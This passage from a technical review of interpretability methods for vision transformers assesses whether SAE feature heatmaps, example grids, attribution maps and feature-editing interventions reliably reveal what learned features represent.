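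This is a lot of manual work, but it covers a small part of the dictionaries. For instance, feature numbers in layer 8 of the supervised model go past 3,000, so 200 features are less than 7% of that layer's features.

### Why the strongest patch was added

The residual replacement study shows the patch that activates a feature most strongly, an idea taken from work on language models, where researchers show the individual words that activate a feature. Showing the strongest patch matters most in early layers, where a feature may fire on a single patch, about 0.5% of a 224-pixel image.

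The strongest images for the L-shaped corner detector (L0#5, feature 5 in layer 0, the first layer) could show a window, a book or a tiled floor. The shape is obvious when the top patches are side by side. But a reader can't tell from those patches that the feature misses corners split across several patches, because each one contains a corner that the feature detected. A reader could find the missed corners in the heatmaps, where they stay dark.

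The foreheads in the patches for the forehead detector (L5#156) look quite different from one another, and only the outlined photographs show that the patches come from the same part of the body.

For late layers, the researchers also found it useful to show class labels and a "logit lens" reading, which applies the model's final classifier to an earlier layer to see which classes that layer favours. Because readers see class names next to the pictures, a high rating in a late layer partly reflects those names.

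### Position detectors and curve detectors

Some features make sense only when a reader combines many displays. Position detectors fire at certain places in the grid whatever the image contains. To find them, the residual replacement study adapted a measure from language models. Let $p_j$ be the share of images in which a feature fires at position $j$, and let $\bar p$ be the average of $p_j$ over all $T$ positions. The score is the mutual information between firing and position:

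$$I = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\left[p_j \log\frac{p_j}{\bar p} + (1-p_j)\log\frac{1-p_j}{1-\bar p}\right]$$

A feature that is equally likely to fire at every position scores zero. One that fires throughout a single column of a 14 by 14 grid in every image, and nowhere else, scores about 0.26 with natural logarithms. If it fires there only half the time, it scores about 0.10. The researchers counted a feature as a position detector if it scored above 0.05 and found that other reasonable thresholds gave similar results.

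They then averaged each detector's activations at every position over many images, which blurs out the content of individual photographs and leaves whatever depends on position. In early layers, the averaged maps showed particular rows, columns or single patches. In deeper layers they were more diffuse, which the researchers think happens because attention mixes positional information. Together, the detectors covered the whole grid.

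The formula gives the score two limitations. First, the maximum score depends on how often the feature fires, so a feature that fires on fewer than one patch in 200 can't reach 0.05, even if it always fires in the same place. Second, the score can't distinguish a feature that responds to position from one that responds to something usually photographed in the same position. A sky feature that fired on 30% of the patches in the upper half of images, and never in the lower half, would score 0.12, more than the half-time column detector. To tell the two kinds apart, a reader has to check individual heatmaps to see whether the feature still fires at the top of a photograph taken indoors.

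The researchers could test curve detectors more strictly. After noticing them in the displays, they drew synthetic images with a curve in each patch and varied the angle and curvature. They then plotted each detector's largest activation at each angle, a graph known as a radial tuning curve. Each curve detector they examined in the second layer responded consistently to a specific angle, and together the detectors covered the full range of angles.

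The feature's response to the drawings is better evidence than photographs containing curves, because the drawings have no wheels or coffee cups that could explain it. It supports the part of the label about angle. Each point on the graph is a maximum over patches and curvatures, so the graph doesn't show how strongly a typical curve activates the feature. The drawings also can't show whether anything other than a curve activates it.

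### Can people use examples to predict a response?

Some evidence that real examples help people comes from earlier work on convolutional networks. In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) showed participants nine images that strongly activated a feature map in InceptionV1 and nine that activated it least, then asked them to choose which of two new photographs also activated it strongly. Participants were right 82% of the time when the examples were synthesised images and 92% of the time when they were real photographs, compared with 50% for guessing. They were also more confident and several seconds faster with the real photographs, which the researchers had included only as a baseline.

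A second experiment compared 23 lay and expert participants and found no significant difference between the groups. It also varied the number of examples. With a single strongly activating image, accuracy was 73% for real photographs and about 65% for synthesised images. With nine strongly activating and nine weakly activating images, accuracy rose to 91% and 72%, respectively.

Borowski and colleagues admit that participants often surprised them by choosing correctly when they couldn't see why themselves. That fits the idea that people pick up patterns they can't put into words. It could also mean that some participants chose correctly without understanding the feature.

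Later studies used a harder task. In the 2021 experiment, Zimmermann and colleagues made two copies of a photograph that strongly activated a unit of InceptionV1 and covered a different part of each with a plain square. Participants had to say which copy still activated the unit more, which requires knowing what in the picture matters. They were right 60% of the time without any examples and about 67% of the time with nine, whether the examples were real, synthesised or a mixture. Blurring everything in the real examples except the most important patch, which does roughly what an outline does, gave no clear improvement. The small gain from examples suggests that people can recognise a matching image without knowing which part of it the unit responds to.

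*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) applied the original task to nine models, including two vision transformers. With real examples, accuracy was around 80% for all nine. Real examples again beat synthesised ones in the seven convolutional models. The researchers did not synthesise images for the vision transformers because the field had no generally accepted way to do it. However, the two photographs in each question came from the extreme ends of the unit's activation range. When the researchers tested two of the convolutional models with photographs from slightly less extreme activations, accuracy fell sharply with real examples and close to chance with synthesised ones.

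All three studies used neurons or whole channels instead of SAE features. In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) tested SAE features from the last or second-to-last layer of six vision transformers. They first checked the older task by replacing the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the ranking, which give almost no information about the unit. Participants should then have scored about 50%, but they were right 60.0% of the time for a convolutional network and 53.6% for a vision transformer. They could use the weakly activating examples to work out what the unit did not respond to, and so eliminate one of the two answers. Part of the accuracy in the earlier studies therefore probably came from elimination.

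Their own test gave participants no answer options to eliminate. Participants saw a synthesised image, nine strong examples and nine heatmaps, and then either clicked where they expected the feature in a new photograph or wrote a short description of it and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The heatmaps were attribution maps, made by hiding random parts of the image and recording the effect on the feature, so they differ from the activation heatmaps in a standard display. The analysis used 13,400 responses from 377 people.

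| Model | Pointing score (chance = 50) | Agreement between descriptions | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B, supervised | 86.0 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| ViT-S, supervised (smaller) | 80.3 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.443 | 3.38 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

These results are fairly good evidence that displays are enough for a working label. After looking at one display of a feature they had never seen before, participants could point to that feature in a new photograph well above chance, in all six models. They did better with models whose features fired on small, confined regions, which gave them something definite to look for. Gu and colleagues run a related prediction test with an AI model as the reader.

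Participants were most confident about DINOv2, even though it had the lowest pointing score and the least agreement between descriptions. Colin and colleagues also found individual features that people named confidently but wrongly.

### What a rating of "interpretable" measures

The yes, maybe or no ratings in the residual replacement study are more like that confidence column than the pointing scores. A "yes" records that a reader found a pattern, but not whether the feature follows that pattern on other images. Someone who looked only at the patches for L5#156 and wrote "fur" could honestly answer "yes", and so could someone who wrote "forehead". Both answers would raise the average by the same amount.

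The blind comparison with neurons partly addresses this problem. If people find patterns in any set of pictures, they should find them in the neurons' displays too, and the two scores should be similar. The gap between the scores is therefore good evidence that features have more coherent top examples than neurons do. It is not evidence that any particular label is accurate, because a coherent set of examples can still support several labels.

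The researchers accept that manual annotation is subjective and that they will have missed some subtle concepts. Their main safeguard was to group similar features, cross-check one another's interpretations and revise them repeatedly. This should catch careless mistakes and idiosyncratic readings, but it is less likely to catch errors caused by the display, because everyone who checks a label sees the same pictures.

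Their stronger reply is that they tested some labels by other means, such as the tuning curves. They also traced which earlier features contribute to a detector for the upper half of a curve (L3#801). Colour-contrast features fed into a line detector, which fed into a simpler curve detector, which fed into L3#801. Researchers had already found the same sequence in InceptionV1. A feature mislabelled as a curve detector would be unlikely to have inputs that fit the label so well.

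Another test used features that mislead the model. Freight cars in ImageNet often have graffiti on them, and the supervised model had learned to treat graffiti as a sign of a freight car. For seven classes with a similar problem, the researchers examined the most influential features for a single image, used the displays to pick out the misleading one, and removed it from the model's computation. For example, they removed a bird-feeder feature for hummingbirds and a eucalyptus feature for koalas. They then measured how well the model could tell images of the real class from images with only the misleading cue, on a scale where 1 is perfect. The score rose from 0.854 to 0.904, while accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 84.9% to 84.8%. A method that analyses all the training images of each class scored 0.917.

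If the "graffiti" feature had represented something else, removing it would probably not have helped with graffiti, so the labels of the removed features seem to have been right. But earlier work had already reported misleading cues in all seven classes, so the researchers knew roughly what to look for in those displays. They had no such guidance for most of the 6,600.

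## The view that the highlighted place may not be the cause

In late layers, a feature may not be responding to what lies under the bright patches of its heatmap, though readers usually assume that it is. For example, they assume that foreheads set off the forehead feature because it lights up on them. But by layer 22 of a 24-layer model, attention has added information from the rest of the image to each token 22 times before the SAE encodes it. If a feature fires on a patch of floor at that depth, the floor token does match the feature's pattern, but the pattern may have come from a face on the other side of the picture.

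People who make this argument want to keep heatmaps but add an attribution map beside each one, showing how much each patch of the input contributed to a particular activation. If a feature fires on a dog's nose because of the nose, the two maps look much the same. The dispute is about how often they differ, and whether attribution maps are reliable enough to identify the cause when they do.

### Tracing an activation back to the image

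Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, developed a method called Causal Feature Explanation. It works backwards from a single number:

1. Pick a feature, an image and a token on which the feature fires strongly. The activation on that token is the target.
2. Divide the activation among the entries of the token's vector, giving each entry credit for its part of the SAE encoder's weighted sum.
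3. Pass the credit back through the transformer, one layer at a time, until it reaches the input patches.
4. Colour each patch by the credit it has received.

The rule for steps 2 and 3 comes from a family of methods called layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). In its simplest form, the credit $R_i$ of an input $i$ is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{\sum_k a_k w_{kj}}\, R_j$$

where $a_i$ is the input's value, $w_{ij}$ is its weight into neuron $j$, and $R_j$ is the credit neuron $j$ has already received. If two inputs contributed 6 and 2 to a neuron with a credit of 8, they get 6 and 2. The total stays the same from layer to layer, apart from whatever the offsets absorb.

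Attention needs its own rule because its weights depend on the image. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026), a study that puts many attribution methods into one framework, explains that some methods treat the attention weights as fixed and send credit only through the values. AttnLRP, the variant that Han and colleagues prefer, also sends credit through the queries and keys. A patch can therefore receive credit for attracting a token's attention as well as for the information it passed on.

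Suppose a feature has an activation of 8 on a floor token and zero everywhere else. The heatmap shows one bright square on the floor. If attribution assigns 6 of that 8 to some pills lying nearby, 1.5 to a face and 0.5 to the floor token, the attribution map is bright on the pills and almost dark on the floor token. Han and colleagues call this attribution map the activation's effective receptive field.

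Attribution can also produce a map for a feature that fires on the CLS token, which has no position in a heatmap. Gu and colleagues trace such features back to the patch features that support them, as a first step towards editing the image.

### The insertion test

Han and colleagues tried their method on CLIP ViT-L/14, which has 24 layers and cuts a 224-pixel image into 256 patches. They trained an SAE on each layer, using 500 million patches from the ImageNet training set.

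An insertion test checked whether the attribution maps found the right patches. The test starts with a blank image and adds patches from the original photograph, beginning with those the map ranks as most important, while recording the feature's activation. If the ranking is good, the activation should recover after only a few patches. The score is the area under the activation curve, which is roughly the average activation over the steps. For example, if the activations after each of four steps are 5, 7, 8 and 8 with one ranking and 1, 1, 3 and 8 with another, the averages are 7 and 3.25, so the first ranking is better.

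The researchers compared rankings by attribution with a ranking by the heatmap. Attribution recovered the activations much better across the layers, and AttnLRP did best of the four attribution methods. Attribution had a modest advantage even for features that fire on the thing they represent.

Part of that advantage may come from how the test treats heatmaps. If a feature fires on three patches, its heatmap ranks only those three and leaves the other 253 tied at zero. Attribution ranks all 256, so it still orders the patches after the third. It would also help to test the attribution map of a different feature in the same photograph. If a map that simply covers the main object recovers most features, we learn little about the particular feature from a high score.

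The blank canvas is a more general problem, since such images don't occur in ordinary use. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) describes how replacing pixels with a fixed colour biases tests like this one. Researchers have little choice with convolutional networks, which need a complete image. With a vision transformer, they can drop the tokens of the missing patches and run the model on the rest, which seems a better test for SAE features too.

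A high insertion score may also come from a different computation than the one behind the model's original answer. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) built maps by directly optimising the insertion score for a classifier's answer. These maps got the highest scores of any method, although they were fragmented and noisy. When the researchers disabled the channels that had supported the original answer in convolutional networks, about 80% of the score survived, because the inserted pixels had produced the same answer through other channels. In a vision transformer, the same optimisation could even produce the target answer from an entirely black image.

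AttnLRP does not optimise the insertion score, so its score is less likely to be inflated in this way. Its advantage over heatmaps is still reasonable evidence that attribution finds patches that can produce the activation. It is a little less certain that those patches produced it in the original photograph.

### Pills, frowns and a patch of floor

The clearest example in the study is a feature the researchers call "Despair". In one picture, its strongest activation is on a patch of background floor, while the attribution map highlights spilled pills. According to Han and colleagues, the feature fires only when spilled pills appear together with a frowning face, and the patch with the strongest activation is some distance from the pills. A reader shown only that patch would see floor. The outlined photograph would help a bit, since the pills and frown are easy to see, but the outline would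 be around the floor.

Another feature seems at first to respond to open mouths. Its attribution maps show that it also needs the eyes and nose, so "roaring face" is a better label. This mistake is subtler because the heatmap is in roughly the right area but shows only part of what the feature depends on.

The researchers estimated how common such features are by checking the first 100 features of each layer and flagging as non-local those whose strongest patches did not match their attribution maps. They found few before layer 9, and all of those fired only on the CLS token. The number rose sharply in later layers and peaked at layer 22, at about 14% of the features checked. Many of the non-local features represented something abstract or composite, such as "knight in armour" or "three".

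The increase with depth is what one would expect if attention is responsible. The 14% figure is much less certain. Even with a random sample of 100 features, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 22%, and the researchers used the first 100 features rather than a random sample. They trained a Matryoshka SAE, which has nested dictionaries, so the first features have to reconstruct the vectors on their own before later ones add detail. The first 100 features are therefore probably broader than most, and broad features may well be non-local more often.

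The judgement was also subjective, as the researchers acknowledge. Because they flagged features by comparing heatmaps with attribution maps, an error in an attribution map could make a local feature look non-local.

### Can attribution maps be trusted?

Attribution maps also have a poor record. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested several popular methods for explaining image classifiers by replacing a trained network's weights with random ones, from the output layer down to the input, and making the maps again. A map that explains what the network has learned should change a lot when the learned weights are replaced.

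Guided Backpropagation's maps hardly changed. Plain gradients, which measure how much a small change to each pixel would change the output, passed the test. Integrated Gradients, one of the methods Han and colleagues later compared, gave a mixed result. The signs of its values became unrelated to the original ones almost immediately, but the outline of the bird in the photograph remained visible after the researchers had randomised many layers. That outline came from the image, because the method multiplies its gradients by the pixel values, but a viewer could easily have taken it for evidence about the network.

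In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels, and some of the maps again looked plausible. They also showed that an edge detector, which uses no network, can produce pictures strikingly similar to some attribution maps.

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that an attribution method can fail a randomization check for reasons other than ignoring the model, such as the choice of task or removing the signs of the attribution scores before comparing them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a guide to reporting such methods, calls the checks necessary but not sufficient.

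*Playing the Network Backward* repeated the randomisation test on a vision transformer. With all the weights random, the maps from one version of LRP still had a rank correlation of 0.454 with the originals, ignoring signs, the highest of any method in the test. But the routes that credit took through the network had changed drastically. The backward calculation therefore contained information about the model, and much of it was lost when the calculation was turned into a map.

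In the same study, the researchers deleted pixels in order of importance and measured how quickly the classifier lost its answer. AttnLRP did best, scoring 6.43 against 8.08 for plain gradients (lower is better). This supports Han and colleagues' choice of AttnLRP, although the test concerned explanations of a classifier's output, not of an SAE feature's activation.

Faulty attribution can affect more than the feature display. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* uses a gradient-based method to estimate how important each SAE feature is, so a bad method could affect which features a researcher examines. A sensible check for a single display is to remake the map with random weights in the transformer. If the new map still outlines the same pills, the original mostly reflected how much the pills stand out in the image.

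### Moving the crop by one patch

Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, measure how much a heatmap moves when the photograph barely changes, without using attribution. For each feature, they take the five ImageNet validation images on which it fires most strongly, enlarge each to one patch wider and taller than the model's input, and cut two crops from it, one from the top left corner and one from the bottom right.

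With a 14 by 14 grid, the two crops share a 13 by 13 region of identical patches. The crops differ only in the position of these patches, which shift by one row and one column, and in the strip of picture along the edges. A feature that depends on a patch's content should fire on the same content in both crops.

To compare the two heatmaps over the shared region, the researchers scale each so that its values sum to one. They then compute the earth mover's distance (EMD), the least total movement needed to turn one map into the other if activation were a pile of sand. The Contextual Dependency Score of feature $j$ is the average distance, relative to the diagonal of the region:

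$$\mathrm{CDS}_j = \frac{1}{k\,(p-s)\sqrt{2}} \sum_{m=1}^{k} \mathrm{EMD}\left(M_{j,1}^{(m)},\, M_{j,2}^{(m)}\right)$$

Here $k = 5$ is the number of images, $p$ is the number of patches along one side of the crop, $s = 1$ is the shift, measured in patches, and $M_{j,1}^{(m)}$ and $M_{j,2}^{(m)}$ are the scaled heatmaps for image $m$.

Suppose a feature fires on a single patch. If it fires on the same content in both crops, the distance and the score are both 0. If the peak moves six columns to the right, the score is $6/(13\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.33$. If half the activation stays in place and half moves six columns, the score is 0.16.

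The researchers trained SAEs on the last layer of three CLIP models and scored every feature. In each model, most features formed a large peak at low scores, with smaller peaks at higher scores. They chose a threshold between the large peak and the smaller ones.

| Model | Threshold | Low-scoring features | High-scoring features | High-scoring share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | 0.14 | 17,329 | 7,247 | 29% |
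| CLIP-L/14 | 0.20 | 27,887 | 4,881 | 15% |
| CLIP-L/14, 336-pixel input | 0.13 | 22,323 | 10,445 | 32% |

In CLIP-B/16, a score of 0.14 means that the activation moved by an average of about 2.6 patches when the image moved by one row and one column. It is surprising that nearly a third of the features show this much movement. In the examples shown, low-scoring features fire on particular objects or visual attributes, and their top images are clearly related. High-scoring features have diffuse heatmaps, and their top images often have less in common, although some sets are broadly related.

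The score covers the whole dictionary without human judgement and is good at detecting features whose position is unstable, but it can miss a feature that fires in a stable but misleading place. The two crops contain almost the same picture, so if a floor patch reliably activates because of pills visible in both, the heatmap doesn't move and the feature scores close to zero. The "Despair" feature could easily count as local by this measure.

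A position detector could also pass. A feature that fires at row 5, column 5 in every picture ignores the content, but its peak moves by one row and one column relative to that content. Its score is $\sqrt{2}/(13\sqrt{2}) \approx 0.08$, safely under the threshold. So although a high score is a good reason to distrust a heatmap, a low score is weaker evidence for trusting it.

### Removing the stable and unstable features

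Ro and colleagues also tested whether the two groups carry different information. They used the SAE to reconstruct the part of each patch vector that came from one group, subtracted it, and trained linear models on what was left. One task was to classify ImageNet photographs. Another was to label every pixel in images from the ADE20K dataset with the kind of thing it belongs to, scored by the overlap between predicted and correct regions.

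| Model | Task | Original | High-scoring features removed | Low-scoring features removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/16 | Classification (%) | 74.82 | 75.54 | 64.86 |
| CLIP-B/16 | Pixel labels | 25.87 | 26.02 | 11.65 |
| CLIP-L/14 | Classification (%) | 80.82 | 81.28 | 78.30 |
| CLIP-L/14 | Pixel labels | 26.66 | 26.44 | 13.89 |
| CLIP-L/14, 336-pixel input | Classification (%) | 80.69 | 82.11 | 82.89 |
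| CLIP-L/14, 336-pixel input | Pixel labels | 24.89 | 24.00 | 15.48 |

Removing the low-scoring features greatly reduced the pixel scores, by more than half in CLIP-B/16. Removing the high-scoring ones made little difference. The pattern was similar for a third task, estimating how far away things are, and for tests of pixel labelling and distance on three other families of vision transformer. The features with stable heatmaps seem to hold most of the information about what is where.

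This comparison is somewhat lopsided, because the low-scoring group has two to six times as many features. Removing that group would probably do more damage even if both groups carried the same kind of information.

Group size can't explain the result for the 336-pixel model, where classification improved after the researchers removed 22,323 of the 32,768 features. What remained was enough to identify the subject of the photograph but not to locate things well, as one would expect if the unstable features describe the image as a whole. The part of the vectors that the SAE can't reconstruct, about 12% of the variance in this model, may also explain some of this result, because it stays in place whichever group the researchers remove.

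### A bright spot on empty sky

Most of the unstable features fire on a few unusual tokens. In CLIP-B/16, the high-scoring group had an average activation of 83 on high-norm tokens and under 2 on the rest. The low-scoring group averaged 10 on high-norm tokens and 32 on the rest.

*Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) first brought wide attention to tokens with a high norm (vector length). In the largest version of DINOv2, most patch tokens had a norm below 100, but 2.37% were above 150. These high-norm tokens tended to appear on patches that looked much like their neighbours, such as plain background. They emerged around layer 15 of 40, and only after the first third of training.

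The researchers trained linear models to find out what information the tokens contained. The models predicted a token's position in the grid correctly 41.7% of the time for ordinary tokens and 22.8% for high-norm ones. High-norm tokens were also worse for reconstructing the pixels of their own patch, but far better for identifying the subject of the picture. In photographs of aircraft, a classifier identified the type of aircraft 17.1% of the time from a single ordinary token and 79.1% of the time from a single high-norm token, not far below the 87.3% from the CLS token.

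Darcet and colleagues suggest that a large, well-trained model learns to recognise patches that add little information and reuses their tokens to store information about the whole image. If a feature for airliners has a bright spot on empty sky, that patch may be where the model stored such information. The spot need not mean that the feature responds to sky, or that the model fails to distinguish aircraft from their background. The location can also be arbitrary. Ro and colleagues found that the high-norm tokens often appeared on different patches when they moved the crop by one patch.

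This may also affect the insertion test, because a mostly blank canvas is full of uniform patches, where high-norm tokens tend to form.

Darcet and colleagues added a few learned tokens, called registers, that belong to no patch and give the model a separate place to store information. When they retrained the models with registers, the high-norm patch tokens disappeared. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) avoids retraining by identifying the neurons that create the high-norm tokens and editing their activations in the already trained model.

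Not every model has the problem. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis and colleagues, 2026) repeated the original experiments on more models. In the largest DINOv2, a high-norm token identified the ImageNet class 68.3% of the time, against 50.0% for an ordinary token. Two smaller models, OpenCLIP-B and DeiT3-M, had a gap of about 10 points. Size does seem to matter within DINOv2, where Darcet and colleagues found high-norm tokens only in the three largest models. DINOv2-small had no real outliers, and its highest-norm tokens were hardly better at identifying the class than the others (57.0% against 55.6%).

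That last result matters for *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, the newest study of these tokens, which reached a rather different conclusion. The study trained separate SAEs on register tokens and high-norm tokens in layer 8 of DINOv2-small, then gave the nine strongest patches for each feature to Gemma 3, an AI model that can describe images. Gemma's descriptions of register features tended to mention high-level concepts, while those of high-norm features mentioned texture and background. The study therefore proposed that high-norm tokens serve as a "texture sink".

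They also set the five most active features to zero and measured how much the model's final patch vectors changed. Similarity to the original vectors fell by 48.17% for register features and by only 0.31% for high-norm features.

There are three reasons to be cautious about the texture account. Neither Darcet and colleagues nor Baxevanakis and colleagues found true outliers in the model the researchers studied. The researchers selected the 2.37% of tokens with the largest norms, a group that exists in any model, whether or not it has outliers. They also say that their findings may not extend to other layers or model sizes.

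The labels also came from the patches under the tokens. If a token on plain sky stores information about an aircraft, its patch still shows plain sky, and any accurate description of the patch will mention background. The method would therefore produce texture labels whether or not the token represented texture. The researchers compared their labels with a second analysis, which translated the activations into CLIP's space, and the two agreed. This gives the labels some support, but I would want to see the same analysis on a model with real outliers before giving up the older account.

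The difference in the removal experiment is hard to interpret too. Zeroing the five least active register features caused almost the same drop, 47.05%, so it mattered little which features the researchers removed. Replacing one whole register token with its average value had little effect, but replacing a second caused a drop of about half. The model seems to stop working normally once it loses too much of its register storage, whatever the individual features represent.

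### Features that fire everywhere except on the object

A heatmap may not show what caused a feature to activate, even in a model with registers. In *Into the Rabbit Hull*, Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE with 32,000 features on a version of DINOv2 with four registers, then looked for the features that contributed most to identifying each ImageNet class. For several classes, including rabbits, foxes and cats, one of the top three was what they call an "Elsewhere" feature. Its heatmap covers much of the picture but has a hole in the shape of the animal.

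The feature in effect marks the patches outside the rabbit in a photograph that contains one. It stops firing when the rabbit is absent, even if the background is the same. Someone who saw only the heatmap would naturally label the feature "background", or perhaps "grass".

Fel and colleagues checked this with a method called RISE, which involves no backward pass and therefore none of the LRP rules. It covers random parts of the image thousands of times and records the feature's activation each time. The importance of a location $i$ is the average activation over all the masks $m$ that leave it visible:

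$$\Gamma_i = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x \odot m) \mid m_i = 1\right]$$

$f(x \odot m)$ is the feature's activation on the masked image. With 8,000 masks for each explanation, the most important region was consistently the animal, where the feature did not fire, so the attribution map was nearly the opposite of the heatmap.

The researchers point out that DINOv2's classifier uses the average of all the patch tokens together with the CLS token. If background patches also carry evidence of a rabbit, that evidence can survive when something hides part of the animal. This is a plausible reason for the model to learn such a feature, but the heatmaps and masks only show what the feature depends on, not why training produced it.

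Elsewhere features are harder to handle than high-norm tokens. They cover large areas, so a reader can't dismiss them as stray bright spots. They would probably also score low on the Contextual Dependency Score, since the background around a rabbit stays in the same place when the crop moves by one patch. Fel and colleagues don't say how many of the 32,000 features behave like this, but they show that such features can be among the most important for a class, so they matter even if they are rare.

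Heatmaps don't show features that fire only on register tokens. This SAE has hundreds of such features, and the examples respond to properties of the whole picture, such as lighting, motion blur or the effect of a wide-angle lens. In a model without registers, some of them might have appeared as bright spots on a wall or a patch of sky.

### When to take a heatmap at face value

Defenders of heatmaps can fairly reply that most features fire on the part of the image that causes them to fire. Even at layer 22, where Han and colleagues found the most exceptions, this was true of about 86 of the 100 features they reviewed. Ro and colleagues put between 68% and 85% of features in the stable group. Both figures may be too high or too low for the reasons above, but neither is evidence that heatmaps are usually misleading. For a researcher who wants working labels for a few hundred features, making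 an attribution map for every one would be a lot of work for a modest gain.

Layer depth is the best first guide to whether the highlighted place is the cause. Before layer 9 in CLIP ViT-L/14, the only exceptions fired on the CLS token, which a heatmap can't show. An edge or corner detector in the first few layers hardly needs an attribution map. Features in the last third of the model deserve a closer look, especially if the proposed label is abstract or involves several objects.

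Isolated bright spots on sky, walls or floors are a reason to doubt that the highlighted place is the cause, and so is an object-shaped hole in the heatmap. There is less reason for doubt when the bright patches fall on the same kind of thing in every photograph. In a model without registers, a display could also print the norm of the strongest token next to its activation. This would take almost no extra work and would identify many of the storage tokens.

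One can check this directly by keeping the bright patches and a small margin around them, dropping all the other tokens, and running the model again. If the feature still fires at close to its original strength, the highlighted area is enough to produce the activation, and the reader can treat it as the cause. "Despair" should fail this test, because a patch of floor contains neither pills nor a frown. An Elsewhere feature should fail too, because the rabbit would be among the dropped tokens. For a display with nine photographs, the test takes nine extra runs of the model, compared with 8,000 for a single RISE map. It would make sense to compute full attribution maps only for the features that fail.

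## The view that only changing the feature shows what it means

An attribution map can identify the patches that make a feature fire, but not which property of those patches matters. If the patches show gravel that is also grey and rough, for example, the feature could be responding to the gravel, the colour or the texture.

Some researchers conclude that a display can only suggest what a feature means, and that finding out requires changing the feature and observing the effect. Gu and colleagues base this argument on pictures of birds and cars, where the differences between categories are small and mostly found in the same few patches.

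### Different properties in the same patches

Suppose one feature represents whether a patch has spots and another represents how dense the spots are. Their activations might look like this:

| Patch | "Spots present" | "Spots dense" |
|---|---|---|
| No spots | 0 | 0 |
| A few spots | 8 | 2 |
| Many spots | 8 | 8 |

Both features fire on the same patches. If the photographs in the two grids all show heavily spotted birds, the heatmaps also match, and a reader would probably label both features "spotted feathers".

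The argument is sound for displays that show only where a feature fires most strongly. It is weaker against displays that include the rest of the range, because a patch with a few spots strongly activates one feature and barely activates the other. Gu and colleagues accept part of this point and describe images with low activations as a kind of indirect intervention, but they say such images can't directly separate properties that occur together. A photograph without spots usually differs from the spotted ones in many other ways, such as species and pose. If every red-headed bird in a dataset also has black wings, no selection of its photographs can show which of the two activates the feature.

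### Editing a feature and decoding the image

Gu and colleagues' method, Reconstructive SAE Intervention, changes one feature in a photograph's tokens and turns the edited tokens back into a picture. For a patch feature, it works as follows:

1. Run the photograph through the vision transformer up to the second-to-last layer, and encode each patch token with the SAE.
2. Rank the patches by the feature's activation. Keep the smallest set that holds at least 80% of the total, but never fewer than four patches.
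3. On those patches, multiply the activation by a number $\gamma$ and add the resulting change to the original token.
4. Run the last layer, then pass the patch tokens to an image decoder, a separate network trained to rebuild photographs from them.
5. Compare the result with the picture decoded from the unedited tokens.

The edit in step 3 is

$$x_p' = x_p + (\gamma - 1)\, f_i(x_p)\, d_i$$

where $x_p$ is the token at patch $p$, $f_i(x_p)$ is the feature's activation there and $d_i$ is its decoder direction. Setting $\gamma = 0$ removes the feature's contribution, $\gamma = 1$ changes nothing and $\gamma = 2$ doubles the contribution. Negative values push the token past the point of removal.

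In a small example, a token has three numbers, $x_p = (3, 1, 2)$, and the feature has a decoder direction of $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$ and an activation of 5. The feature contributes $5 \times (0.6, 0.8, 0) = (3, 4, 0)$. With $\gamma = 0$, the edited token is $(0, -3, 2)$, and with $\gamma = 2$ it is $(6, 5, 2)$. The third number never changes, because the decoder direction is zero there.

Suppose the feature fires on eight patches with activations of 10, 6, 5, 4, 2, 1, 1 and 1, which sum to 30. The activations of the selected patches must then total at least 24. The first three total 21 and the first four total 25, so the method edits four patches. It moves the patch with activation 10 two and a half times as far as the patch with activation 4.

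Adding only the change to the original token matters because an SAE never reconstructs a token perfectly. If the researchers decoded the SAE's reconstruction instead, the picture would also include reconstruction errors, and a reader might attribute them to the feature.

One example is a feature that fires on birds' tails. The photographs with high and low activations suggest that it responds to pale tail feathers, but it could also be responding to the tail's pose or prominence, or to whether the bird is flying. When the researchers increased the feature, the tail turned brighter and closer to white. This supports the label "bright white tail feathers", which is more specific than the photographs alone could support.

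The edit is stronger evidence that the feature represents whiteness than that it doesn't represent pose. The edit changes a few patches and leaves the other tokens unchanged, so brightening feathers is easy but redrawing a perched bird in flight is hard. A feature for flying birds might therefore produce only a small change around the tail, which a reader could easily mistake for a change in colour or texture.

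### Tracing a CLS feature to patches

The image decoder takes only patch tokens, so changing the CLS token would not change the picture. To edit a CLS feature, Gu and colleagues first find patch features that affect it.

They calculate the gradient $g_p$ of the CLS feature's activation at every patch, which gives the direction in which a small change to that token would raise the activation fastest. They keep the smallest set of patches that accounts for 80% of the total gradient length. For each patch feature $i$, they then compute a sensitivity and a score:

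$$q_{p,i} = g_p^\top d_i, \qquad \sigma_i = \sum_p \left| f_i(x_p)\, q_{p,i} \right|$$

The sensitivity $q_{p,i}$ estimates how much the CLS feature would change if the token moved along $d_i$. Multiplying it by the feature's activation gives a high score only to features that are both influential and present in the photograph. For example, a feature with a sensitivity of 0.01 and an activation of 50 scores 0.5 on one patch, while a feature with a sensitivity of 0.3 and an activation of zero scores 0. When the researchers selected 128 features by sensitivity alone for comparison, 96% were inactive on all the selected patches.

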